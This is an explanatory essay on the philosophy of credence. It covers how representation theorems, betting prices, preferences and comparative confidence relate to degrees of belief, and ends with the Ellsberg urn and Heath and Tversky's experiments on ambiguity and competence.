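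A *numerical realist* thinks that at most one set of numbers describes Clara's credences correctly. Students new to decision theory often assume this, which is natural if they picture her with "0.7" in her head. Elliott argues that Hájek's reply to Zynda also depends on numerical realism. Hájek considered the suggestion that 0.7 and 7.3 are the same credence on different scales. His reply, which he called "flat-footed", was that probabilism is about probabilities as the standard axioms define them, and Zynda's numbers are not probabilities. Philosophers who want a broader doctrine, which also covers transformed credences with a transformed rule, should state it in those terms.

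Elliott answers that only functions can obey the axioms of probability, and credences are not functions. They are probably patterns of connection between neurons. So probabilism must mean that some probability function can accurately represent a rational person's credences. This can be true of Clara even if 7.3 and 3.7 represent the same credences equally well. That seems right, so Hájek's reply works only against someone who already thinks that 7.3 and 0.7 represent different states of mind.

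A *scalar realist* allows a change of unit. If we multiply Clara's credences by 10 and use 7 and 3, the ordinary rule still gives every preference correctly, just as it does if we multiply all her utilities by 10. This is like converting a length from metres to centimetres. The ordinary rule fails with Zynda's 7.3 and 3.7, so a scalar realist doesn't allow them.

A *structural realist* replies that when we change the scale, we should expect the rule to change too. Suppose we write a length of 2 metres as 10 to the power 2, or 100, and a length of 3 metres as 1,000. To find the total length of two such rods laid end to end, we now multiply and get 100,000, which stands for 5 metres. A spring that pulls with 2 newtons for every metre of stretch pulls with 6 newtons at 3 metres. If we write forces in the same way, the spring's law changes from "multiply by 2" to "square", since 1,000 squared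 is 1,000,000, which stands for 6 newtons, but the spring itself hasn't changed. Likewise, the structural realist says, Zynda's rival and the multiplicative one describe Clara's original credences in another notation. Elliott's recipe allows any one-to-one rescaling, even one on which a higher number means less confidence.

Such a permissive view could easily turn into constructivism. To prevent this, Elliott requires a translation to preserve every preference and to convert credences and utilities separately, each by a fixed formula applied number by number. The state-dependent rival fails this requirement. Earning 20 dollars has utility 2 in the original description, but in the rival it has utility 2.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and no formula applied to 2 alone can give both.

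The rank-dependent rival is more complicated because it also applies a function to probabilities, in this case the square root. On the usual interpretation, expected utility theory is the special case in which attitudes to risk make no difference, so a Clara who takes square roots has a taste for risk that the original Clara lacks. One could instead treat the credence of 0.49 and the square root as together making up a credence of 0.7, but Elliott says that 0.49 would then be only one component of what 0.7 describes.

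| Credences in rain and in no rain | What else changes | Who counts this as the same state of mind as 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | Nothing | Scalar realists, structural realists, constructivists |
| 7.3 and 3.7 | Subtract the utility once for each event | Structural realists, constructivists |
| 5.01 and 2.00 | Raise to a power and multiply | Structural realists, constructivists |
| 0.49 and 0.09 | Add an attitude to risk | Constructivists |
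| 0.5 and 0.5 | Make utilities depend on the weather | Constructivists |

Zynda's own response was a weaker realism. If 0.7 and 7.3 describe the same credence, he reasoned, then only the properties they share can be real. The same must hold for every other credence function that gives the same preferences when combined in some way with some representation of value. He thought these functions would share only a ranking of events from less to more likely, which makes credence "a purely ordinal notion". It would then be a fact that Clara thinks rain is more likely than not, but not a fact that she thinks rain is more than twice as likely as no rain. He combined this with Maher's view that credences and utilities are essentially a device for interpreting preferences. Christensen reports that Zynda defended the choice of probabilities over their rivals on practical grounds.

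Elliott objects that shared properties are the wrong test. Lengths add in metres but not on the multiplicative scale, yet it is still a real fact that two rods laid end to end make a longer rod of a definite length. Zynda's test also admits too many descriptions if we apply it literally. The state-dependent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 combine "in some way" with Clara's values to give her preferences, and on that description she doesn't think rain more likely than no rain, so even the ranking fails the test.

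Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, ask what we would lose if credences were only rankings. You would easily choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. A natural explanation is that the two credences are far apart in the first case and close together in the second. Theories of evidence also need these distances, which a ranking leaves out, because scientists want to know how much an observation should raise their credence in a theory.

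### Two jobs the theorems cannot do

Meacham and Weisberg's main conclusions are about representation theorems in general. They argue that the theorems do not establish what credences and utilities are, and do not justify the norms that our credences should obey the laws of probability and that we should maximise expected utility.

Their central example is a Sherlock Holmes who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now feels sure that a certain course of action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. A theorist who applied Savage's method to his preferences would attribute to him the credences and utilities he had before the blow.

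One might reply that nobody could be in such a state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an additional assumption about minds that doesn't follow from the theorem, and ask what could support it.

The claim that people's preferences obey the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe their credences might be empirical. But people often choose in ways that are hard to reconcile with expected utility. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could protect the theory by including love of a bargain in their utilities, but if we do this for every impulse and habit, utility becomes whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain.

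A weaker claim is that expected utility theory approximates our choices well. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, equally general, predict choices better, such as rank-dependent theories and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. An even weaker claim is that Savage's numbers would describe our credences *if* our preferences obeyed the axioms. There is no evidence against this claim, but there is none for it either, because we have never met people whose preferences obey the axioms. Similarly, we would have no reason to believe someone who claimed that we would have no bodily desires if we were perfect utilitarians.

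The assumption might instead be a definition, so that "credence" means the number that Savage's method produces. Then most people have no credences, because their preferences break the axioms. Those who do have credences maximise expected utility by definition, so there is no point in telling them that they ought to.

The part of this argument that depends on people's inconsistency may be answerable. In *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, Neth proves a theorem with weaker assumptions, which allows a theorist to define or measure the probabilities of people who are partly irrational and don't maximise expected utility. But Holmes remains a problem, because any method that works from preferences alone must attribute the same credences to him before and after the blow.

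The argument for the norms has the same weak point. As the example of Jones and his whisky showed, obeying the axioms only makes a person representable as maximising expected utility. To go further, a defender needs what Christensen calls Representation Accuracy, the principle that if a person's preferences fit a unique pair of probabilities and utilities, those are her actual credences and utilities. This principle is either an empirical claim without evidence or a definition that makes the norms trivial. Meacham and Weisberg also note other critics' complaint that such an argument, if it succeeded, would lead to the implausible conclusion that nobody should value money more on wet days than on dry ones.

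A defender could adopt the pragmatic reading and claim only that a rational person acts as if she had such credences and maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg think that this "gives up the game", because it amounts to saying that our preferences should obey the axioms, which the argument assumed from the start. This is a little harsh, because it is useful to know that anyone who obeys the axioms can make every decision from one list of probabilities and one of utilities.

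### Christensen's norm in place of the definition

Christensen rejected Representation Accuracy in 2001, partly because credences do much more than guide choice. But he thought the argument could work without it. The argument's conclusion concerns only ideally rational people, so the link between credence and preference has to hold only for them, and it can hold because rationality requires it.

Christensen could not require rational people to maximise expected utility, because the usual definition of expected utility already assumes credences that obey the laws of probability. He started instead from an early step in Savage's proof, where "rain is more probable for Clara" *means* that she would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather. Christensen turned this definition into his norm linking prizes and credences, which he called Informed Preference. Clara would violate the norm,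 and so make a mistake, if she were more confident of dry weather but still preferred to stake the prize on rain. Under Savage's definition, this combination is impossible.

With this norm, the argument is that a rational person's preferences obey Savage's axioms, and her credences match those preferences in the way that Informed Preference requires. Only one probability function matches those preferences, so it gives her credences. Christensen thinks the norm would appeal to people who have never heard of the rule for adding probabilities, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion.

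Meacham and Weisberg found a gap in the last step. Only one probability function matches the preferences, but any non-probability function that ranks events in the same order also matches them. Their example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which would give Clara a credence of about 1.33 in rain and about −0.57 in no rain. If Elliott's structural realism is right, this example does little to weaken the argument, because these numbers are only another notation for 0.7 and 0.3.

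The rank-dependent credences are a better example. A Clara with credences of 0.49 and 0.09 also satisfies Informed Preference, and on the usual interpretation her psychology really is different. The state-dependent Clara, with credences of 0.5 and 0.5, prefers to stake money on rain although she is no more confident of rain. Her preference is not a mistake, because money is worth more to her if it rains. Money is therefore not the kind of prize that the norm needs, and we can't tell from her choices alone which prizes are.

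Meacham and Weisberg grant that a weaker conclusion follows for people to whom the norm applies. Such a person must rank events as a probability function would. For example, if she thinks A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, she must think "A or C" is more likely than "B or C". But they find this rule more plausible than the axioms about preference that are supposed to establish it, so the argument is unlikely to convince anyone who doubts the rule.

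Elliott suggests that the ranking may be enough for probabilism, which requires only that a probability function represent the person's credences accurately. Whether it is enough depends on whether a credence of 0.49 combined with a taste for risk is really different from a credence of 0.7. The rank-dependent Clara is as confident of rain as she is that one of tickets 1 to 7 will be drawn from the ten, so her credence in that is also 0.49. Her credence in each single ticket is 0.01, although she is sure that one of the ten will be drawn. If she knows that the draw is fair, that knowledge makes these credences wrong, whatever she prefers.

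The same check does not identify the state-dependent Clara. Money is worth the same to her whichever ticket is drawn, and her credence in tickets 1 to 7 is 0.7, as it should be. She is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on those seven tickets for the same prize, yet her credence in rain is 0.5. To learn this, we would need evidence besides her choices, such as how much rain she has seen lately or how much a dollar matters to her on a wet day.

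## A monk with beliefs and no preferences

Clara's choices fit a credence of 0.7 in rain even if her credence is 0.5 and money matters more to her on wet days. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a man whose choices reveal nothing about his credences. A Zen monk looks across a valley, confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. But he is indifferent among all things. He doesn't prefer a dollar to nothing, so he has no preference between a bet that pays a dollar if the mountain is Everest and one that pays a dollar if it is K2.

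Eriksson and Hájek also describe two characters more ordinary than the monk. One owns a sports team and bets on it out of loyalty. The other is a puritan who refuses all bets, however favourable.

Suppose the owner thinks her team has an even chance of winning, but pays 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it wins. Her betting price is then 70 cents, although her credence is 0.5. The puritan can be fairly confident of rain and still name no price for a bet on it, so a person can have a credence without a betting price. But he takes an umbrella when he expects rain, so an account that ties credence to preferences in general could still fit his case. The monk is a problem even for that account, because he has no preferences.

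### Credence as a price

On the usual reading, de Finetti defined credence as a fair price for a bet, so the step from action to belief needs no defence. A crude version of this view counts only the bets a person makes, and a better one counts the bets she is disposed to make. The owner, the puritan and the monk are counterexamples to both.

The view also undermines a natural explanation of why people bet. We might say that a woman paid 70 cents for the bet on rain because she was fairly confident it would rain. If her confidence were only her readiness to pay 70 cents, we would be explaining that readiness by appeal to the same readiness. A defender can answer that dispositions do explain things, since a glass may break because it is fragile. But the woman's confidence also explains why she cancelled a picnic and took in the washing. Unlike a list of dispositions, a single state that causes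 all these actions explains why they go together.

Another objection rests on the difference between defining a quantity and measuring it. A car battery has a voltage before anyone connects a voltmeter, so the meter can misread it. But if we define a metre as the length of a certain rod in Paris, the rod can't be too long. Betting prices can mislead us about a person's credence, as the owner's do, so they measure credence rather than define it.

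Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* argues that de Finetti also thought bets measure a person's opinion without defining it. De Finetti did call for an "operational definition" of probability, but he explained that he meant one "based on a criterion which allows us to measure it", and he described the opinions that a person's decisions reveal as not directly observable. He worried that people don't value every unit of money equally, and that someone facing a bookmaker has a reason to disguise her real opinion. Neither worry would make sense if her opinion were by definition whatever price she accepts. When he later replaced bets with a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, he gave no sign that he thought he had changed the meaning of "probability". Berkovitz concludes that he was neither a behaviourist nor a reductionist. The argument is persuasive about de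 Finetti's later work, which Berkovitz concentrates on, though even there some passages read naturally as definitions.

Berkovitz reads de Finetti instead as an instrumentalist, who took credences to be tools for managing uncertainty. Obeying the laws of probability is then only a small part of having good credences. People should also base them on rigorous reasoning from all their information, which the Sahara traveller with his 99-cent price for rain has not done. The same idea explains why de Finetti gave no probability to claims that nobody could verify. A bet on such a claim would never pay out, so a credence in it would be useless.

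On this reading, objecting that a Dutch book gives only a practical reason to obey the laws of probability begs the question. If a credence is a tool, a defect in how it serves us is a defect in the credence. This reading makes the belief step easier but weakens the truth step. De Finetti rejected the idea that science approaches the truth, and held that no observation can refute a probabilistic theory. He thought scientists could have good reasons to replace a theory that accounted poorly for the phenomena, but someone who wants to know whether a theory is true needs more than that.

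### Betting as a measuring instrument

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that bets measure credences but are distinct from them. On his view, acting as if the probability is 0.7 doesn't entail having a credence of 0.7, but in suitable conditions it is good evidence of it. The owner and the puritan are then cases where betting fails as a measure. Jeffrey compared betting to a thermometer, which is reliable within its range even though it fails at extreme temperatures.

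Rabinowicz and Eriksson argue that this comparison is too generous, because in some cases a bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Ramsey had already noticed this problem and compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which changes the distribution of charges that produced the field. For example, a man may be confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he bets on it, he may lie awake trying to win, so he should not pay a price that matches his confidence.

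The way a bet is offered can also change the prices someone will accept without changing their credence. Suppose a bookmaker proposes a bet on a tennis match at 50 cents for a $1 payout, but won't tell you whether you are buying or selling it until you agree. You think the players are evenly matched, and the proposal doesn't favour either of them, so your credence stays at 0.5. But you refuse the bet because you suspect that he knows who will win and will choose his side accordingly.

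According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, the price a person should pay for a bet reflects her credence that the proposition would be true if she made the bet, supposing she gets the opportunity to make it. She should pay 70 cents for a dollar bet only if that credence is at least 0.7. It equals her plain credence in the proposition only when neither the opportunity nor the bet makes a difference.

Bets on a person's own actions are worse still, because they may have no single rate. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that whether someone accepts such a bet depends on how much she stands to gain. Suppose a woman slightly prefers staying at home to going to the cinema. She would refuse to pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she goes, because a gain of 10 cents isn't worth the trip. But she would pay 90 dollars for a bet that returns 100, and then go, because she would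 gain 10 dollars. The price is nine tenths of the prize in both cases. Some defenders of betting rates conclude that people have no credences about a choice they are making. But the argument applies equally to a choice she will make next year, and it is hard to believe she has no opinion about that.

The thermometer is reliable within a known range, but a better-informed stranger could offer a bet on anything. Rabinowicz and Eriksson therefore think that we cannot mark off a class of propositions for which betting is reliable. They are right about propositions, but we can often control the circumstances. If an experimenter chose the bets by lottery and told the subjects so, they would have no reason to treat an offer as a clue about the weather. The lottery doesn't help with the man who wants to sleep. Controlling the circumstances also requires someone to judge when a price is a fair guide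 to a credence, which nobody could do if the price defined the credence.

A defender of the definition might borrow an idea from the theory of dispositions. A wire can be disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, even though a circuit breaker would open at that moment and prevent it. Similarly, a person might be disposed to pay 70 cents for a bet but lose that disposition when somebody offers it to her. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this idea attractive but doubt that a disposition exists if the condition that should trigger it regularly removes it. Another suggestion is to ask what your exact double in some other possible world would bet about events in ours. The double's bets could not cause anything here, so they would not keep you awake, but the double might still learn something from the offer. We could keep adjusting the double's situation until the bets matched your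 credences, but we would need to know your credences already to tell when they did.

### Working back from preferences

Ramsey, Maher and the American philosopher David Lewis looked beyond bets to the whole pattern of a person's preferences, and attributed credences and desires to her together. This approach handles the team owner, because loyalty is one of the things she cares about, and the puritan, who has plenty of preferences besides those about gambling.

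Maher and Ramsey differ on how firmly a pattern of preferences settles a credence. Maher treats credences and utilities as devices for interpreting preferences. He holds that if all of someone's preferences maximise expected utility with a certain probability and utility function, that is enough for these to be her credences and utilities. On his account, acting as if the probability is 0.7 entails believing to degree 0.7, as long as "acting as if" covers all her preferences and not just a few bets. Ramsey was more cautious. He called the degree of a belief a "causal property" of it, so a belief comes before the preferences it helps to produce. His method recovers credences only if we assume that preferences arise as his psychological theory describes.

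Lewis used two principles for interpreting a person. The interpretation should make her behaviour rational, including how she would change her preferences if she learned something new. It should also be charitable, attributing beliefs and desires that make sense for someone with her evidence and her life. He later added that we should interpret a type of internal state by what it does in typical members of a population. An unusual individual might therefore have a credence of 0.7 that doesn't make him act as if the probability is 0.7. So for Lewis, acting as if an outcome has a certain probability is good evidence that a typical person believes it does, but an unusual person might act that way without the belief.

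In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) defends this tradition against the monk example. He grants that a person's preferences at a given time don't always settle her credences at that time, but he doubts that many people ever thought they did. Savage, for example, knew that people who break his axioms also have credences, and his method for finding credences applies only to people who obey the axioms.

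Elliott thinks the difficulty remains even if we deny that anybody could be like the monk, indifferent to everything, including a kick in the shins. Theorems like Savage's yield a unique probability function only by assuming that a person has an enormous range of preferences. Most people's preferences are sparser, so several sets of credences fit them. Elliott calls this the "non-denominational monk" problem. For example, someone whose only preference was to strengthen the dam could have any credence in the flood above one in a thousand.

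Elliott's own view is that the link between credence and preference is one of the most important things about credence, that any account of when a person has a given credence must include it, and that it explains better than anything else why we can measure credences with numbers. He doesn't claim that credences are preferences, or that we can define them by preferences alone.

The claim about numbers depends on a simple calculation. Suppose that, for Sally, winning a dollar has utility 10, winning nothing has utility 0, and a bet that pays a dollar if it rains has utility 7. The bet's utility is seven tenths of the way from nothing to the dollar, and that fraction is her credence that it will rain. The scale runs from 0 to 1 because a bet can't have a lower utility than its worst result or a higher one than its best. "Twice as confident" means that the bet lies twice as far along the scale,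 and we can compare Sally's credence with someone else's because the fraction doesn't depend on the units of their utilities. Elliott does not offer this as a definition, since real people don't follow expected utility theory exactly. But he points out that the main alternatives to the theory use a similar calculation.

### Two monks and a robot

Elliott responds to the monk example by imagining two such monks, Zee and Zed. They have had the same experiences and neither wants anything, but their credences differ slightly. Lewis's principles give no basis for assigning them different credences. The monks have no preferences now and would have none whatever they learned, and charity treats them alike because their lives and evidence are the same. One of them may have responded badly to the evidence, but he still has those credences.

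Elliott's solution is to ask what the monk would prefer if they kept their credences and began to want things. He illustrates this with a transparent robot, Robo, which runs on a decision theory resembling expected utility theory. Its head has two compartments, labelled "bel" and "des", each of which can be in many states. Different combinations of states often produce the same preferences, so we cannot infer the states from Robo's behaviour. But we can work out what Robo would prefer if one compartment stayed the same and the other changed.

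Suppose one state of the "bel" compartment amounts to credence 0.7 in rain and another to credence 0.6. One state of the "des" compartment gives a first prize utility 1, a second 0.7 and a third 0. In that state, Robo with credence 0.7 is indifferent between the second prize and a bet that yields the first prize if it rains and the third if it doesn't. With credence 0.6, the bet is worth only 0.6, so Robo prefers the second prize. Each "bel" state therefore has its own profile of possible preferences, even if both produce the same preferences at the moment. Zee and Zed have no preferences, but their credences still differ in the preferences they could produce.

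This answers Eriksson and Hájek's claim that the possibility of the monk refutes every account that ties credence to preference by definition. It does not solve the problem of Clara and her wet-day money. Elliott's argument works if each prize has the same utility in all weathers, but the "des" compartment might make prizes matter more when it rains. We could then read every "bel" state as having three sevenths of the odds on rain that we first assigned it, and every "des" state as valuing wet-day prizes, relative to dry-day ones, seven thirds as much as we first thought. A state that we took for a credence of 0.7 would then count as a credence of 0.5. Both readings imply the same preferences for every combination of states, so learning what Robo would have preferred in other states would not show which is right.

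Elliott says the robot is also an idealised case. Human brains don't implement any decision theory exactly, so we can at best look for a state that fits the theory well enough. And if Robo malfunctioned, we would have to interpret its states by what they do when it works properly. Elliott therefore expects only a strong correlation between having certain credences and having certain preferences.

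### What else a credence does

In 2001 Christensen raised a different objection, that credences affect behaviour in many ways that don't involve weighing pros and cons. A woman's confidence that people will like her may help her come across well, and an athlete who expects to fail may perform badly. Rabinowicz and Eriksson add that credences influence emotions, inferences and the formation of desires. Credences also respond to evidence. Given all these connections, Christensen finds it suspicious to define credence by just one of them, even an important one.

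This suggests a broader functionalism, on which a credence is a state that does most or all of these things. Acting as if the probability is 0.7 is then evidence for a credence of 0.7, but other evidence can outweigh it. A man might sell weather insurance at prices that imply a 0.7 chance of rain, yet be astonished when it rains and have learned nothing that would make him expect it. His prices fit a credence of 0.7 but his surprise and his evidence do not, so we should hesitate to say that he has that credence.

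Elliott accepts that the other roles matter, but argues that preference can still have a special place among them. In his toy model, a certain credal state has three roles, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and guiding preferences has weight 3. A state counts as that credal state if the roles it plays have a total weight of at least 4 and no rival scores higher. A state that doesn't guide preferences can score at most 3, and one that plays only that role scores exactly 3, so both fail. In this model, guiding preferences is therefore necessary but not sufficient for being that credal state.

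Elliott supports giving extra weight to preferences with the example of a child who has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts in a way best explained by confidence that there is one. We interpret the child by the behaviour, not the evidence. The example is good, but it supports giving weight to behaviour in general, not to preferences in particular. A frightened child also trembles and can't sleep, and Christensen would include those effects of belief on his own list. Elliott's main reason for the extra weight is that, in his view, no other role explains the numerical scale as well.

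Whatever the exact weights, his model alone doesn't justify the step from acting as if outcomes have probabilities to believing that they do. If something made a person choose as if the probability were 0.7, no matter how her desires changed, it still would not count as a credence if it played none of a credence's other roles.

Eriksson and Hájek drew a more radical lesson from their cases. They proposed treating credence as a basic concept, which we can describe by its relations to evidence, preference and much else but should not define in terms of any of them. The monk, the owner and the puritan then cause no trouble. But acting as if the probability is 0.7 no longer entails having that credence. Whether it is even evidence of that credence depends on what else we know or accept, such as that the person usually acts on her beliefs, or that she should. The weakness of the proposal is that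 it doesn't explain what makes her confidence in rain 0.7 instead of 0.6.

### Comparing confidence instead of preferences

Hájek jokes that if your preferences obey the usual axioms, we can also represent you as full of warring voodoo spirits. His point is that fitting a representation doesn't mean having the mind it describes. Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, replies that the serious versions of these arguments always assumed some account of what credences are. The remedy is to state that account as a premise and then prove that the theorem's probabilities do what the account says credences do.

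Konek's own account starts from *comparative confidence*, which means being more confident of one thing than another, or equally confident of both. Savage reduced this to a preference about prizes, but Konek treats it as a judgement in its own right. Two people in nirvana could be indifferent among all prospects and still disagree about which of two mountains is more likely to be Everest.

On this account, a credence is an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Your credences are the estimates that make the best sense of your comparisons. Konek's example is a grandmother who forecasts the weather from feelings in her bones and the behaviour of the cows. You doubt her methods, but your weather app's estimates turn out to support exactly her opinions. If she thinks rain is likelier than not, for instance, the app gives it a probability above 0.5.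 The app's estimates make sense of her opinions even if she has never thought of a number, and they would do so even if no app or forecaster had produced them.

The best estimates are the closest to rational among those that most strongly recommend the person's comparisons. If rational estimates are the ones that obey the laws of probability, a man who thinks only that rain is likelier than no rain is described equally well by any credence in rain above 0.5 and below 1, such as 0.51 or 0.99. Konek accepts this result because such a man has very few opinions.

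Richer comparisons narrow the range. Suppose Ashan thinks rain is as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn with 99 black balls and 1 white one, while Bilal thinks it is as likely as drawing a black ball from an urn with 51 black and 49 white. If each thinks that every ball in his urn is equally likely to be drawn, their credences are 0.99 and 0.51, which helps explain why Ashan takes an umbrella and Bilal doesn't. The numbers come from their comparisons, not their preferences. This challenges Elliott's claim that preference has a unique part in explaining the scale, though Elliott thinks the rival explanations have shortcomings of their own.

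The account also covers irrational people, but with less certain results. Imagine a man who is equally confident that it will rain, that it won't rain, and that it will both rain and not rain. The only thing he is more confident of is that it will either rain or not. No probabilities fit these comparisons, because the contradiction must have probability 0, and then the other two would have probability 0 as well. The estimates that fit therefore give all three the same number *x* and give the certainty a higher number. The nearest probabilities are 0 for the contradiction, 0.5 each for rain and no rain, and 1 for the certainty. Konek measures nearness by squared differences, and *x*² + 2(*x* − 0.5)² is smallest when *x* is 1/3, so the man's credence in a contradiction is 1/3. If we added up the absolute differences instead, it would be 1/2, even though the man's confidence is the same. The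 exact figure therefore partly reflects the theorist's choice of measure.

Konek can easily account for the monk, whose comparisons give him credences regardless of his indifference. To connect credences with choices, Konek suggests a norm close to Christensen's, that you should prefer to stake a better result on whichever event you are more confident of. The monk satisfies it trivially, since he doesn't prefer any result to any other.

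Clara can also have a credence of 0.5 on this account, if she is exactly as confident of rain as of drawing one of tickets 1 to 5 from the ten and thinks each ticket equally likely. Her preference for staking money on rain then satisfies Konek's norm only if we count a dollar on a wet day and a dollar on a dry day as different results. Her comparisons determine her credence, which her bets did not, but Konek's account takes these comparisons as given without explaining what makes it true that she has them.

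## Bets that do not match judged probability: the Ellsberg urn and later experiments

Clara and the monk are imaginary, but real people also bet in ways that no probability function fits. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg published the most famous example in 1961 as an objection to Savage's axioms.

### The urn

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow, but nobody will say how many are black. You draw one ball without looking, and the four bets pay these amounts in dollars:

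| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Nora would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Many people choose as she does. In both choices she takes the bet whose odds she knows. Exactly 30 balls win the bet on red, while anywhere from 0 to 60 might win the bet on black. Exactly 60 balls win the bet on "black or yellow", while anywhere from 30 to 90 might win the bet on "red or yellow".

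No probability function fits both choices if she maximises expected utility. If she prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, red must be more probable for her than black. Adding the probability of yellow to both makes "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow", so she should prefer to bet on "red or yellow", but she prefers to bet on "black or yellow". Her choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The two bets in each choice pay the same if the ball is yellow, yet her preference reverses when that shared payment changes from 0 to 100 dollars.

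We could redescribe Clara's credences by supposing that money mattered more to her on wet days, but a similar redescription fails for Nora. If she swaps a bet on red for a bet on black, she loses 100 dollars if the ball is red and gains 100 if it is black. Swapping "red or yellow" for "black or yellow" has the same effect. Whatever her credences are, and however much money matters to her after each colour, the two swaps change her expected utility by the same amount, so the theory can't explain why she refuses one and wants the other. Her attitude to risk can't explain it either, as long as her credences are probabilities. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, make this point about a similar case with two urns, where people's choices conflict with any rule that uses probabilities in a reasonable way.

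### What Nora might believe

Nora knows that a third of the balls are red, so it is hard to deny that she has credence 1/3 in red. But if Savage's method defined what a credence is, we would have to say that she has no credences.

A milder suggestion is that Nora has credences that don't sum as probabilities do. David Schmeidler proposed a theory of this kind in 1989. Her credences might be 1/3 for red, 1/6 each for black and yellow, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/2 for "red or yellow", and ranking the bets by these numbers gives her order of preference. However, Schmeidler suggested only that people behave *as if* they had such credences, so his theory, like Savage's, leaves open what they believe.

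Nora might instead have an *imprecise credence*, which a single number can't express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses of such models in statistics, psychology, philosophy and economics. One common model is a set of probability functions. Every function in Nora's set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a cautious rule under which a person values each option at the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, while the bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The rule therefore favors red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as Nora does.

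Some functions in the set favour red over black and others favour black, so the set alone gives Nora no preference between them. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* makes this point while defending the use of sets. On that view, there are good reasons to give up the axiom that a rational person can compare any two acts, and choices like Nora's can then be rationally permissible. But something besides the set has to explain why she has a definite preference. The 1989 rule explains it by her caution, which is an attitude and not a belief.

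Once we allow such an attitude, Nora may not need an imprecise credence. She could have credence 1/3 in each colour and dislike betting at unknown odds. Suppose she takes 0.1 off the value of any such bet. The bet on red is then worth 0.33 and the bet on black 0.23, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.57. On this description she thinks red and black are equally likely, so an observer who inferred from her first choice that she thinks red is likelier would be wrong.

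These descriptions attribute different beliefs to Nora but fit the same choices, so we need evidence of her beliefs that doesn't come from bets. In *Preference and Belief*, Heath and Tversky (1991) report an unpublished study by Parayre and Kahneman that used two boxes of balls. In one, exactly half the balls were red, and in the other the proportion could be anything. Of the 58 people who chose a box to bet on for 100 dollars, 60 percent chose the known box and 26 percent the unknown one. In another part of the study, 72 people judged which draw was likelier to be red, using a scale based on lengths so that nobody had to name a number. The known box was favoured by 38 percent and the unknown one by 22 percent, which was not a significant difference. This suggests that many people who avoid the unknown box don't think it less likely to win.

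The study also found that some bets do reflect beliefs. When the known box had 5 percent red balls and the unknown box had anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, 47 percent of people thought red was more likely from the unknown box and 28 percent thought it was more likely from the known one. People who had to bet at similarly low odds also preferred the unknown box, by 74 percent to 12. Someone who looked only at the bets might have called this a taste for unknown odds.

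### Judging a probability, then betting on it

Heath and Tversky asked people for probabilities before offering them bets. In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, geography and sports. They rated their confidence in each answer from 25 percent, a guess among four options, to 100 percent. A student who was 75 percent confident, for example, then chose between betting that the answer was right and betting on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100.

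The students' choices depended on how confident they were. If they had bet according to the probabilities they judged, they would have had no reason to prefer either bet, and if they had disliked unknown odds, they would always have preferred the bag. Among students who played for money, 29 percent of choices favoured their own answer when their confidence was 50 percent or less, 42 percent when it was between 50 and 75, and 55 percent when it was 75 or more. Among those who took part for course credit, the figures were 22, 43 and 69 percent. When Heath and Tversky made the lottery 6 percentage points better than the student's stated confidence, 70 percent of choices at high confidence still favoured the student's own answer.

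Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people like betting on subjects they feel competent in. The first experiment couldn't separate competence from confidence, because the two rise together. So they asked 108 students open questions about the future, such as which film would win the next Oscar for best picture. The students guessed, estimated their chance of being right, and said whether they knew the subject well. When they put their chance below half, they preferred betting on their own guess to a lottery with that chance of winning 61 percent of the time on subjects they knew well, and 36 percent on others. Predictions of football games and the 1988 presidential election gave similar results, and well-known and less-known contests differed at every level of judged probability.

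In one experiment, 23 students who knew a lot about politics and little about football, or the reverse, ranked sets of three bets that they judged equally likely to win: a lottery, their own prediction in their stronger subject and their own prediction in their weaker subject. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.64 for the stronger subject, 2.12 for the lottery and 2.23 for the weaker subject. Yet the lotteries would have won 69 percent of the time and the predictions in the stronger subject only 60 percent.

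These students judged three bets equally likely to win and still preferred one to another. An observer who inferred their credences from their bets would conclude that a football fan was more confident of winning a bet on a football prediction than of winning a lottery, even though the fan had given both a 70 percent chance.

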